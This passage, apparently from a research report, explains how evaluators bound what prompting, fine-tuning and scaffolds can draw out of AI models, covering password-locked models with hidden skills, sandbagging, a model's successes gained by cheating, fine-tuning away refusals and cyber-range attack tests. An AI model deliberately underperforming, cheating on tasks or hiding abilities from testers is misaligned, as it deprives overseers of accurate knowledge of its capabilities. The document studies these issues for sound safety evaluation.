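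Notes may also help a model avoid repeating its failures. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the ten earlier programs with a written summary of what had gone wrong, only about 12% of new programs matched one of the ten, fewer than when the model had no record. However, Reflexion, which stores such lessons, did worse than keeping the full record in Song's puzzles. A summary can leave out the detail that matters, and a mistaken rule in a memory file will mislead every later attempt that relies on it.

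Anyone can copy a memory file, so if one user's agent spends a week learning to operate an unfamiliar machine, another user can start with that agent's notes. Ending the session or clearing the supplier's own memory won't erase what the agent learned, because the user can paste saved notes into a new prompt. A reviewer can read notes in plain language, but the preserved reasoning in ARC Prize's test is opaque to outsiders, which makes it harder to check what the model has learned.

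### Capability as a curve

A curve describes a model that improves with practice better than a single success rate does. The curve, p(n), is the model's chance of success on attempt n when it has the record of its earlier attempts. Most benchmarks measure p(1), which can be far below p(100). One model's curve can also start lower than another's and end higher, as it did for some of Lin's models.

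A buyer who will use a model for months wants to know the level at which p(n) settles. A safety reviewer may care more about the chance of at least one success in n attempts, if an attacker needs only one. That chance can only go up with more attempts, even if the model learns nothing, so a tester should compare it with the chance for the same number of independent attempts. Either measure is meaningful only if the tester states what feedback the model received, what it could remember and whether it started with notes.

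Several things can flatten these curves before a model masters a task. Lin and colleagues stopped at three attempts because their models' context windows held only about 32,000 tokens. A long record can also hurt performance. When Song and colleagues ran their creative writing test for another 50 attempts, Self-Refine levelled off and then got worse, probably because its context had grown so much, while the loop with rewards kept improving. A model that scores its own work can stop improving once it wrongly gives its answers high scores. And if every early attempt fails, the record may contain too little to learn from. Shalev and colleagues give this as a likely reason why their trained reflector did worse than an untrained one on their hardest type of task when it saw only three attempts per round.

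Most of these limits can be raised. Longer context windows, better notes and more accurate scorers would all let a model keep improving past the point where it levels off today, so a plateau in one test is weak evidence of a fixed limit.

The information in the feedback sets a firmer limit. In standard Mastermind, the player looks for a sequence of four pegs in six colours, so there are 6<sup>4</sup> = 1,296 possibilities. The clues show how many pegs are right, and with them a perfect player never needs more than five guesses. If the only feedback were "right" or "wrong", each wrong guess would rule out only one sequence. Even a perfect player would then need about 650 guesses on average, and no improvement in the model could lower that number. If a lock has a random four-digit code, gives no clues and allows ten guesses, any model's chance of opening it by guessing is at most one in a thousand.

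## Does fine-tuning show the most that any prompt could bring out?

Nobody can try every 2,000-token prompt, let alone every manual or record of earlier attempts that a user might put before a question. Fine-tuning seems to offer a way around this. A tester trains the model on good examples of a task and then measures how well it does. If the model still fails, the tester concludes that no prompt would have made it succeed.

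This conclusion depends on two assumptions:

1. If a prompt can get a model to do something, some change to the weights can too.
2. Training will find that change or a better one.

The first assumption seems plausible because a prompt changes only the network's input, while fine-tuning changes the network itself. The second seems plausible because a training algorithm can calculate which small change to each weight would reduce the error, whereas someone looking for a better prompt has to choose among separate words and mostly guess. Both assumptions often hold, but each has exceptions that matter to a safety reviewer.

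### What a prefix can't change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, compared fine-tuning with prefix-tuning, which is more powerful than ordinary prompting. In prefix-tuning, a training algorithm chooses lists of numbers to place before the input at every layer of the network. Most of these prefixes have no equivalent in text, but every text prompt has an equivalent prefix, so a prompt can't do anything that a prefix can't.

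In a single attention layer, a prefix can draw attention away from the input, but it can't change how the rest is shared out:

new attention to token j = old attention to token j × (1 − attention to the prefix)

Suppose a layer gives three input tokens 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention. If a prefix takes half, the tokens get 30%, 15% and 5%, still in the ratio 6:3:1. The layer's output therefore becomes a mixture of its old output and the prefix's contribution, whereas fine-tuning can change the ratio between the tokens.

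Petrov and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a one-layer network they trained to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. Accuracy was 85% after fine-tuning all the weights and 0% with a tuned prefix. The network had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and no prefix could make it attend to the largest first.

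Prefixes did much better at selecting skills that a network already had. Petrov and colleagues trained a network on four tasks with no indication of which one to do, and it performed the right task about a quarter of the time. A tuned prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. In a 40-layer network trained on the same four tasks, a prefix could even combine two of them, sorting the digits and then adding 1 to each, with 93% accuracy. But accuracy was only 1% on a task that required a new skill, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurred.

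These results support the first assumption, at least for small networks. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, using the Bayesian account of in-context learning. If a prompt only supplies evidence to a pretrained predictor, some tasks require changing the weights.

The limit is less strict in deeper networks, because a prefix in one layer changes what the next layer receives and so can alter attention there. Petrov and colleagues first wrote that prompts and prefixes "cannot" learn tasks requiring new attention patterns, but changed this to "may not be able to" when they published the paper in 2024. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed the attention patterns of large language models considerably, especially when the prefixes were long, but still performed badly. Fixed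 attention may therefore not be the main reason that prefixes perform worse than fine-tuning in large models.

### A prefix that contains the answer

A later theorem by the same three researchers seems to point the other way. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that a single attention head with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function, as closely as anyone likes, if it gets the right prefix. (The inputs have to be lists of numbers scaled to length 1.)

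Each element of the prefix stores a point p<sub>k</sub> and the function's value there, f(p<sub>k</sub>). For a new input x, the head computes a weighted average of the stored values:

output = Σ w<sub>k</sub> f(p<sub>k</sub>) / Σ w<sub>k</sub>, where w<sub>k</sub> = exp(λ x · p<sub>k</sub>)

Stored points closer to x count more in the average, and a larger λ shifts more of the weight to the nearest ones. A forecaster could estimate a village's temperature the same way, from readings at the nearest weather stations. With enough stations, the estimate can be as accurate as the forecaster wants.

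The prefix may have to be extremely long. For inputs of nine numbers, the length that the proof guarantees is enough grows by a factor of more than 10<sup>113</sup> each time the permitted error halves, though a better proof might lower that figure. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, proved a related theorem for networks with one layer and one head, and showed that the number of prompt elements needed to memorise a dataset can grow exponentially. Even pretraining is unnecessary in principle. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate a very broad class of functions if the prompt consists of suitable lists of numbers.

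The two results by Petrov and colleagues are consistent. The sorting network had to change how it compared the digits in its input, and a prefix can't make a single layer do that. The universal head only has to compare its input with the prefix, which contains the answers. Petrov and colleagues chose the head's weights by hand, and they think pretraining on real data is very unlikely to produce a model that works like their full construction for sequences.

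The theorem still provides a counterexample to the first assumption. Without a prefix, a head that receives a single token can attend only to that token, so its output is a linear function of the token, whatever its weights. Fine-tuning the head therefore can't make it compute a curve that it could compute with the right prefix. A full language model has other layers that can store curves in their weights, but a long prompt still gives it information that fine-tuning may not have supplied.

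Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model on 200 questions about the laws of an invented country, without showing it the legal code. The model may still fail questions about articles that the training didn't cover, while a user who pastes the whole code into the prompt gets the right answers. The fine-tuned model's score is a ceiling only for prompts that don't add such material. To set a ceiling that covers users who have the code, the tester has to include the code in both the training and the test.

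### Models with hidden skills

To test whether training finds a skill that a prompt could bring out, the tester has to know what the model can really do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this problem by hiding skills on purpose. They fine-tuned models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password showed the models' true level. They then fine-tuned the models again, without the password, to see how much of that level they could recover.

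They count a skill only if some prompt can bring it out without also supplying it. This excludes prompts such as the legal code, or a dictionary in a translation task.

The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Recovery depended heavily on the training material:

| Training material | Result |
|---|---|
| One or a few good solutions to coding or mathematics problems | Recovered most of the hidden performance |
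| A few hundred correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Recovered most of it |
| Solutions written by a weaker model, however many | Better than the weaker model, but often far below the true level |
| Good explanations of the mistakes in faulty programs | Improved quickly, but stayed well below the true level |
| Rewards for correct answers, when early attempts sometimes succeeded | Often recovered most of it |
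| Rewards for correct answers, when early attempts almost never succeeded | Slow improvement or none |

A single worked solution could be enough because the model could already program and only had to learn that it should write good programs. Multiple-choice questions probably took more examples because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a page of code.

Fine-tuning on one subject often restored the hidden skills in others too, even when each subject had its own password. This helps safety reviewers, who may have good examples for only part of what worries them. But fine-tuning didn't work well when the examples came from a subject in which the model's ability had never been hidden.

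The failures matter more for the second assumption. When the examples came from a weaker model, adding more of them didn't bring performance up to the true level. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the evidence from an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude. On the task of explaining mistakes in programs, even good examples fell short, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well. Examples written by the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate always brought performance close to the true level, but a tester looking for an unknown skill doesn't have such examples.

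Real hidden skills may be harder to recover than these. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning changes a model's existing capabilities very little, and that more fine-tuning can restore one that seems lost. A skill hidden by fine-tuning may therefore be unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on tiny networks trained with the password rule from the start. Recovering those networks' skills took two to four times as many examples, though the number was still small.

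In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with other ways to bring out hidden skills. They tested password-locked models and a second kind designed to be harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden skill in both kinds, but activation steering, which adjusts the numbers inside a model while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the harder models. Their results also suggest that combining methods works better than using one alone, so a tester should try good prompts on the fine-tuned model as well.

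### Bringing out a skill or teaching it

Fine-tuning can also lead testers to overestimate what prompts could bring out. The sorting network in Petrov's experiment couldn't sort in descending order with any prefix the researchers found, but it could after fine-tuning. A tester who reported its fine-tuned accuracy of 85% as what prompts might bring out would have been measuring a skill the network had learned from the fine-tuning.

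If fine-tuning overestimates what prompts can bring out, the result is still an upper limit, and a cautious reviewer may accept some error in that direction. But a model can learn a great many tasks from enough training examples, and a test that counts all of them as capabilities rules out nothing. How much this matters depends on what users can do. If they can download the weights or fine-tune the model through the supplier's service, they can also teach it new skills, and the reviewer should count the ones that are easy to teach. If they can only write prompts, the reviewer needs to distinguish skills the model already had from those that fine-tuning added.

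The size of the improvement doesn't settle this. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define elicitation as making a model more likely to do things that it could already produce with a realistic number of attempts and amount of searching. Creation extends the range of things it can produce. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original. The best possible result then multiplies the odds between two answers by a factor that depends on their rewards:

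new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the right answer earns a reward of 1 while every other answer earns 0. With β = 0.1, the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of about 22,000, and the success rate goes from 0.1% to 96%. A user who could make thousands of attempts and recognise a correct answer already had access to this skill, even though it looks new.

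### Measuring how much training adds

Bringing out a skill that a model already has should take only a little information, and teaching it a new one should take more. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) turns this idea into a quantity that a tester can calculate from the records of a training run.

They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends the answers one at a time, in a code based on the model's predictions, so an answer that the model expects takes few bits. If the model gave the correct answer a probability of p, sending it costs −log<sub>2</sub> p bits. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way. Excess description length (EDL) is the total cost of sending the answers, minus what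 it would cost to send the same number of new answers with the fully trained model:

EDL = Σ ℓ<sub>i</sub> − n × L<sub>test</sub>

Here ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the loss on answer i before the model has trained on it, n is the number of answers, and L<sub>test</sub> is the trained model's average loss per answer on new questions. The difference is the information the model has learned and can use on new questions.

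Take ten yes-or-no questions. A model that is guessing gives each answer a probability of 50%, which costs 1 bit. If it gives the right answer a probability of 93%, the cost falls to about 0.1 bits. Three invented cases show how EDL behaves:

| What happens during training | Cost of the ten answers | Cost of ten new answers afterwards | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first answer costs 1 bit and each later one 0.1 | 1.9 bits | 1 bit | 0.9 bits |
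| The cost falls steadily from 1 bit to 0.1 | 5.5 bits | 1 bit | 4.5 bits |
| A coin toss decides every answer | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits |

The first two cases have the same starting accuracy and the same final accuracy, so comparing scores before and after training couldn't distinguish them. The first looks like elicitation, because one example was enough, and the second looks more like teaching. In the third, training taught the model nothing that helps with new questions, so the EDL is zero even if the model memorised all ten answers.

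Experiments on real language models show that a small amount of information can be enough to bring out a capability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, an earlier paper by Donoway and colleagues (2025), measured the gap in performance between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of that gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. If a model scored 20% before fine-tuning and 80% after, closing half the gap would raise its score to 50%.

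One hundred parameters at 16 bits each hold 1,600 bits, about as much as a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. This doesn't prove that a 100-token prompt could match the effect of fine-tuning 100 parameters, but a reviewer should take the possibility seriously.

*Bits That Count* (2026) applied EDL to several families of models, on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Bringing out a skill a model already had took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to reach a similar level. A few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out much of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

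A low EDL shows that the model needed little information from fine-tuning to learn a skill, which isn't quite the same as showing that it already had the skill. A simple new rule, such as which of the labels "foo" and "bar" goes with good reviews, can also take little information to learn. Donoway and colleagues point out that part of an early improvement may also come from learning the answer format.

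A high EDL also doesn't rule out a short prompt that works. EDL depends on the training method and the examples, and a short instruction can convey some rules far more concisely than examples can.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used a related idea to look for unwanted behaviour. They trained a random fraction of the available parameters on examples of a behaviour, then divided the resulting score by the score from training all of them. For one model they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an earlier search through a very large number of prompts had found some that made it falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When they trained 5% of the parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

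This separation disappeared when Kane and colleagues trained all the parameters, so unrestricted fine-tuning alone would have made the three behaviours look equally easy to bring out. However, their method measures a model's tendencies more than its abilities, and they haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Where the ceiling can be too low

For safety, underestimating the most a model can do is worse than overestimating it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by Joshua Clymer, gives several reasons why fine-tuning might lead to an underestimate.

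Good examples may be scarce. Experts have to write them, which is expensive, and for a dangerous task there may be only a handful. Greenblatt's single worked solution was enough partly because the models had practised those kinds of problem. Clymer also describes a tester who has ten dangerous tasks, trains a model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model fails one of the test tasks, the tester can't rule out that examples of that task would have helped.

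The best approach for a model may also be one that no human would demonstrate. In one set of research engineering tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to copy the experts might learn to check less often and do worse. Models may also know things that the people writing the examples don't, such as who is behind an anonymous account with a recognisable writing style. Reinforcement learning can in principle discover such approaches because it rewards results rather than imitation. But the model has to try a good approach before training can reward it, and Greenblatt's models hardly improved when their early attempts almost never succeeded.

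Clymer's last reason is that a model may be able to learn in context over longer tasks than developers can train it on. Suppose training on tasks that last a few days gave a model a general ability to learn, so that it can keep learning a job for a month. Developers may be unable to train it directly on month-long tasks, because the usual training methods for networks that carry information forward from step to step often fail on very long sequences. Fine-tuning then can't show how good the model would be after a month, although letting it work for a month would.

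Clymer is referring to models with an internal memory that they update as they work. Scaffolds that save notes in files create a similar difficulty with current models. GPT-6 Astra mastered unfamiliar games by playing them. A tester who fine-tuned it on other games and then allowed it one short attempt at a new game would have missed most of that ability.

Models might also deliberately do worse in a test than they could, which fine-tuning would often correct but might not always.

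Experiments with hidden skills can show how serious some of these problems are, but only up to a level of performance that someone has already seen. In Greenblatt's experiments, testers could use the password to see how well each model could do. An ordinary model has no password, so when its score stops rising, a tester can't tell whether fine-tuning has reached the limit of the model or only the limit of the examples.

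## How do evaluators bound what prompting could reach on a given task?

No single method, including fine-tuning, reliably reveals the most a model can do, so evaluators usually ask only whether the people they are worried about could get it to do something dangerous. In best-effort elicitation, evaluators try to do this themselves, with at least as much effort and skill as those people. If they fail by a wide enough margin, they conclude that those people would probably fail too, at least for now.

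### From a worry to a test

Joshua Clymer's essay for Redwood Research sets out four steps for checking, for example, whether a customer with no security training could use a model offered online to take over a small firm's computer network. The evaluator first chooses a measure of the bad outcome, which can be a yes or no or a count, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into a company's code each month. The evaluator then builds a safe task that resembles the dangerous one, finds out how well the model can do on it, and estimates from that how it would do in reality.

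The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges to bound what prompting could get a model to do in a cyberattack. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. The test is easier than a real attack because the model starts with access to an undefended network. This makes it useful for setting a ceiling, since a model that can't complete the easy version is unlikely to manage the real attack. Success is harder to interpret because a real network might have defenders who would stop the model.

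A model may also fail because it refuses the task. Evaluators can ask the developer for a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with every request. Guidelines from METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, class refusals as "spurious" failures, meaning those that a small fix would remove. Another example is a software bug that cuts off the instructions. The guidelines recommend fixing such failures and running the task again, or counting the attempt as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. The guidelines also describe failures whose fixes involve trade-offs. For example, an agent may check its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens, and telling it to hurry would help on this task but might hurt on others.

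The evaluators then search for better prompts, tools and scaffolds, and give the model more time to work. They do this on practice tasks and keep a separate set for the final test. They should seriously try to fix real failures on the practice tasks, but any that remain in the final test count as failures. Without separate tasks, a team could tune its scaffold so closely to the practice set that the model does worse on everything else, which would make the estimate of what prompting could reach too low.

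At the end of an evaluation, METR wants the evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. The best check on that declaration is to have another team try. Evaluators can also run the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which has a hidden skill they should be able to find. In 2024, METR called its guidelines informed guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them.

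### A team at least as good as the users

Clymer's central idea is that the test team stands in for the users, so its failure is reassuring only if the team is at least as capable as they are. In his example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for terrorists who act alone. There are probably fewer such terrorists than contractors, and each contractor is likely to be more skilled. A reviewer can argue about this comparison without knowing how the model works internally.

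The team should also match the users' budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, attempts of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. One thousand attempts would cost around $10,000, which a small criminal group could afford. AISI and Irregular recommend calculating the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If one attempt in 200 works and each costs $10, a success costs $2,000 on average.

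Users also differ in whether they can recognise a success. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit many answers to each question from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Scores rose by 25.2 percentage points when models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. Even the smaller gain depends on counting a question as solved if any answer was correct, so a user who couldn't pick out the right one would gain less. Someone breaking into a network usually knows when it has worked, so a hacking test should give the model that feedback.

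### What 300 failures show

If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If a team makes 300 attempts and all of them fail, it can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, the team would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. For n failed attempts, this limit is approximately 3/n.

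That may not be low enough. If the true rate is 0.5%, there is a 22% chance that all 300 of the team's attempts will fail, but a user who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995<sup>1000</sup>).

| Failures, with no successes | Upper limit on the success rate (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Nearly 100% |
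| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 5% |

To show from failed attempts alone that a user's chance of success is at most 5%, the team needs about 58 times as many attempts as the user will make. If the user will make 1,000 attempts and each of the team's attempts costs $10, the test would cost about $584,000. The team's attempts also have to be at the same task. If it divides 300 attempts equally among 30 tasks, it learns little about any one of them, because ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%.

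Measuring partial progress can provide better evidence for less money. AISI counts how many of the 32 steps in The Last Ones a model completes. If no attempt gets past the fifth step, success is probably much further away than if several attempts fail at the final step, even though both results count as failures on the whole task.

More attempts don't solve the problem of the best prompt. The rate p is an average over the prompts that the team tried, and one excellent prompt can hide in a low average. Suppose the team chooses a certain prompt with probability w, and that prompt succeeds at a rate q. It contributes w × q to the average, so

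q ≤ p / w

If p is at most 1%, a prompt that the team picks half the time can succeed at most 2% of the time. For a prompt that it picks once in 10,000 attempts, the formula gives a limit of 10,000%, which rules out nothing. If the team would never think of a prompt, w is zero, and testing other prompts can't limit that prompt's success rate, however many attempts the team makes. Testers could have given text-davinci-002 the plain MultiArith questions a million times without discovering the effect of adding "Let's think step by step".

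A claim about the best prompt therefore depends on how good the search was. A best score that was still rising when the search stopped is one sign that the search was incomplete. What later searches found can help reviewers judge how much an earlier one probably missed.

### How much do later efforts add?

Early evidence suggested that testers could miss much of what a model can do. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published ways to improve a trained model, including better prompts, tools and scaffolds. They expressed each improvement as the extra training computation that would have had the same effect. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.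 The review included no new experiments, and researchers tend to publish the methods that work, so a typical attempt at improvement probably achieves less.

METR (2024) measured how much fine-tuning, better prompts and better tools improved an agent's performance on 195 tasks, including programming, web research and repairing servers. An agent built on the raw pretrained version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 30% for one built on the version OpenAI had fine-tuned by June 2023. METR then improved the prompts and tools and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but this increase could have been due to chance. OpenAI's fine-tuning seems to have brought out most of the model's ability on these tasks, though METR expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

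More recent comparisons of scaffolds support the same conclusion. METR (2026) tested whether its simple general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back by comparing them with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had developed for their own models. METR repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in only 14.5% for GPT-5. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by no more than eight percentage points. However, the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, which matters for a user on a fixed budget.

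These small differences are between scaffolds that work reasonably well. A scaffold that interferes with the model can hide much more of its capability. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. An evaluator can't assume that the next improvement will be small just because the average one is.

Running time makes a large difference on some tasks and hardly any on others. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. They also let the models submit answers repeatedly and summarise earlier parts of their context.

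| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in this study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

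The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains there varied widely between models. The two software benchmarks already had generous limits, which partly explains why raising those limits added so little.

To judge whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the token limit:

growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log<sub>10</sub> 2

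Dividing the score gain from the last doubling of the limit by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, estimates how many percentage points a tenfold increase would add if the trend continued. An estimate below one point counts as a plateau. If the last doubling raised a score from 60% to 60.2%, the estimate is 0.2 / 0.301, or about 0.7, so the score has levelled off. If the score rose to 60.5%, the estimate is about 1.7, and a longer test would probably find more improvement. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the highest limit, as were all ten models on a related set of AISI hacking tasks. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual limit.

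Larger token budgets help especially on hacking tasks. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, the length of the longest task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. For the best models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in models' progress through AISI's cyber ranges. In software engineering, however, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon barely changed when METR raised its token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million.

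AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an exploit. Newer models also tend to make better use of extra tokens, so a token limit that was high enough for last year's model may be too low for this year's. If the score is still rising at the limit, it is a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Adding a margin

Since later efforts may find more, evaluators leave a gap between the best score they obtained and the level they consider dangerous. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, is a worked example. METR measured the length of software task that the model could complete half the time, then checked how wrong that figure might be:

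| Estimate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| Main result | 2 h 42 min |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Counting successes the model got by cheating | 3 h 50 min |
| Upper end of the 95% confidence interval | 5 h 50 min |
| Worst case for OpenAI's models by April 2026 | 13 h 25 min |

For the worst case, METR combined the uncertainty in the measurement with the uncertainty in how fast earlier models had improved, and took a value near the top of the resulting range. It judged that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short for an AI system to greatly speed up AI research or survive on its own outside human control, the dangers it was studying. This left a wide margin, which covered new models over the next six months as well as better use of the existing one.

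Part of the argument depended on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify. The company told METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically and had not suppressed relevant abilities in the model. OpenAI's staff also had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

A margin based on a trend fails if progress speeds up. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than this trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. When a model passes every task, evaluators need harder ones to set a ceiling.

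Evaluators may also have to admit that they have no upper bound. In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. That level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. This wording is right for a safety decision because it places the burden of proof on showing that the model falls below that level. A reviewer who instead waits for proof that a model is dangerous will take every weak test as reassurance.

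### How quickly a negative result expires

To account for improving methods, Clymer proposes rerunning the evaluation at intervals and assuming that nothing changes within each interval. The intervals may need to be short. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had got stuck on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model from further development, and it completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The April result was still correct for the version AISI had tested, but within weeks it was no longer true of Mythos Preview in general, so a bound should name the exact version of the model.

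Zero Energy, a harder range, went unsolved for only a little longer. It simulates a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both newer models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). By the same calculation as before, this puts its success rate above 78% with 95% confidence.

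That figure applies only under the conditions of the test. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, on a network with no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra under other conditions a few months earlier. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in every simulated network attack in one set of tests but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. The two results are compatible, and a reviewer who knew only one could badly misjudge the model.

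There is some evidence that a bound can be sound for current models and still need replacing when the next ones arrive. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares models released in different periods. In each period, performance levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens, but that number rose over time.

### Which users, and for how long?

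The defence of best-effort elicitation is that a bound can be useful without covering every possible prompt. An evaluator could claim, for example, that until 1 March a customer without security training who spends up to $10,000 on the service has less than a 5% chance of taking over a network like the one in the test. Engineers similarly state load limits for bridges for certain vehicles and with regular inspections. A company that runs the model on its own computers can also enforce some of these conditions by limiting the number of requests, watching for repeated attempts at an attack, and withdrawing the model if a new test goes badly.

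Users can undermine the bound by sharing what they find. Even if only one user in a million discovers a prompt that works, the others can use it without any skill once it is posted online. The test team therefore has to match the best searcher among all the users, along with everything that searcher can read. Clymer concedes that no team is more competent than the whole open-source community, but argues that a team can stay stronger than a lone attacker because it can read the same published methods. This works only if the team keeps testing and the company can act on what it learns before many people have used the new method.

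After a company releases a model's weights, it can't stop people from fine-tuning away the refusals, making as many attempts as their computers allow, or using the model for years. So before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate what a determined attacker could achieve with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) explains that testing only the released version would have missed what attackers could do by fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers therefore fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below the "High" level of its safety framework in both areas.

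OpenAI's training methods were among the best in the field, so its team was probably a good substitute for most attackers at the time. METR (2025) reviewed the plan and made 17 recommendations, though OpenAI had asked only for changes it could complete within 14 working days. The result is harder to rely on over time, because methods for fine-tuning and scaffolding have continued to improve since 2025 and people can apply them to the same weights. If a new test showed that gpt-oss-120b could now reach the "High" level, OpenAI could warn people but couldn't take the model back.

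Bounds on closed models also become less useful as open models catch up. In 2025, AISI found that the best models with downloadable weights were 6 to 10 months behind the leading closed models. By July 2026, it measured a smaller gap, although it cautioned that open models might not match the most recent advances as quickly. Even if a company correctly shows in spring that its customers can't use its model for a certain attack, by winter they may be able to download another model that can do it, with no limit on how often they try.

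## Can tests on some tasks predict performance on tasks nobody listed?

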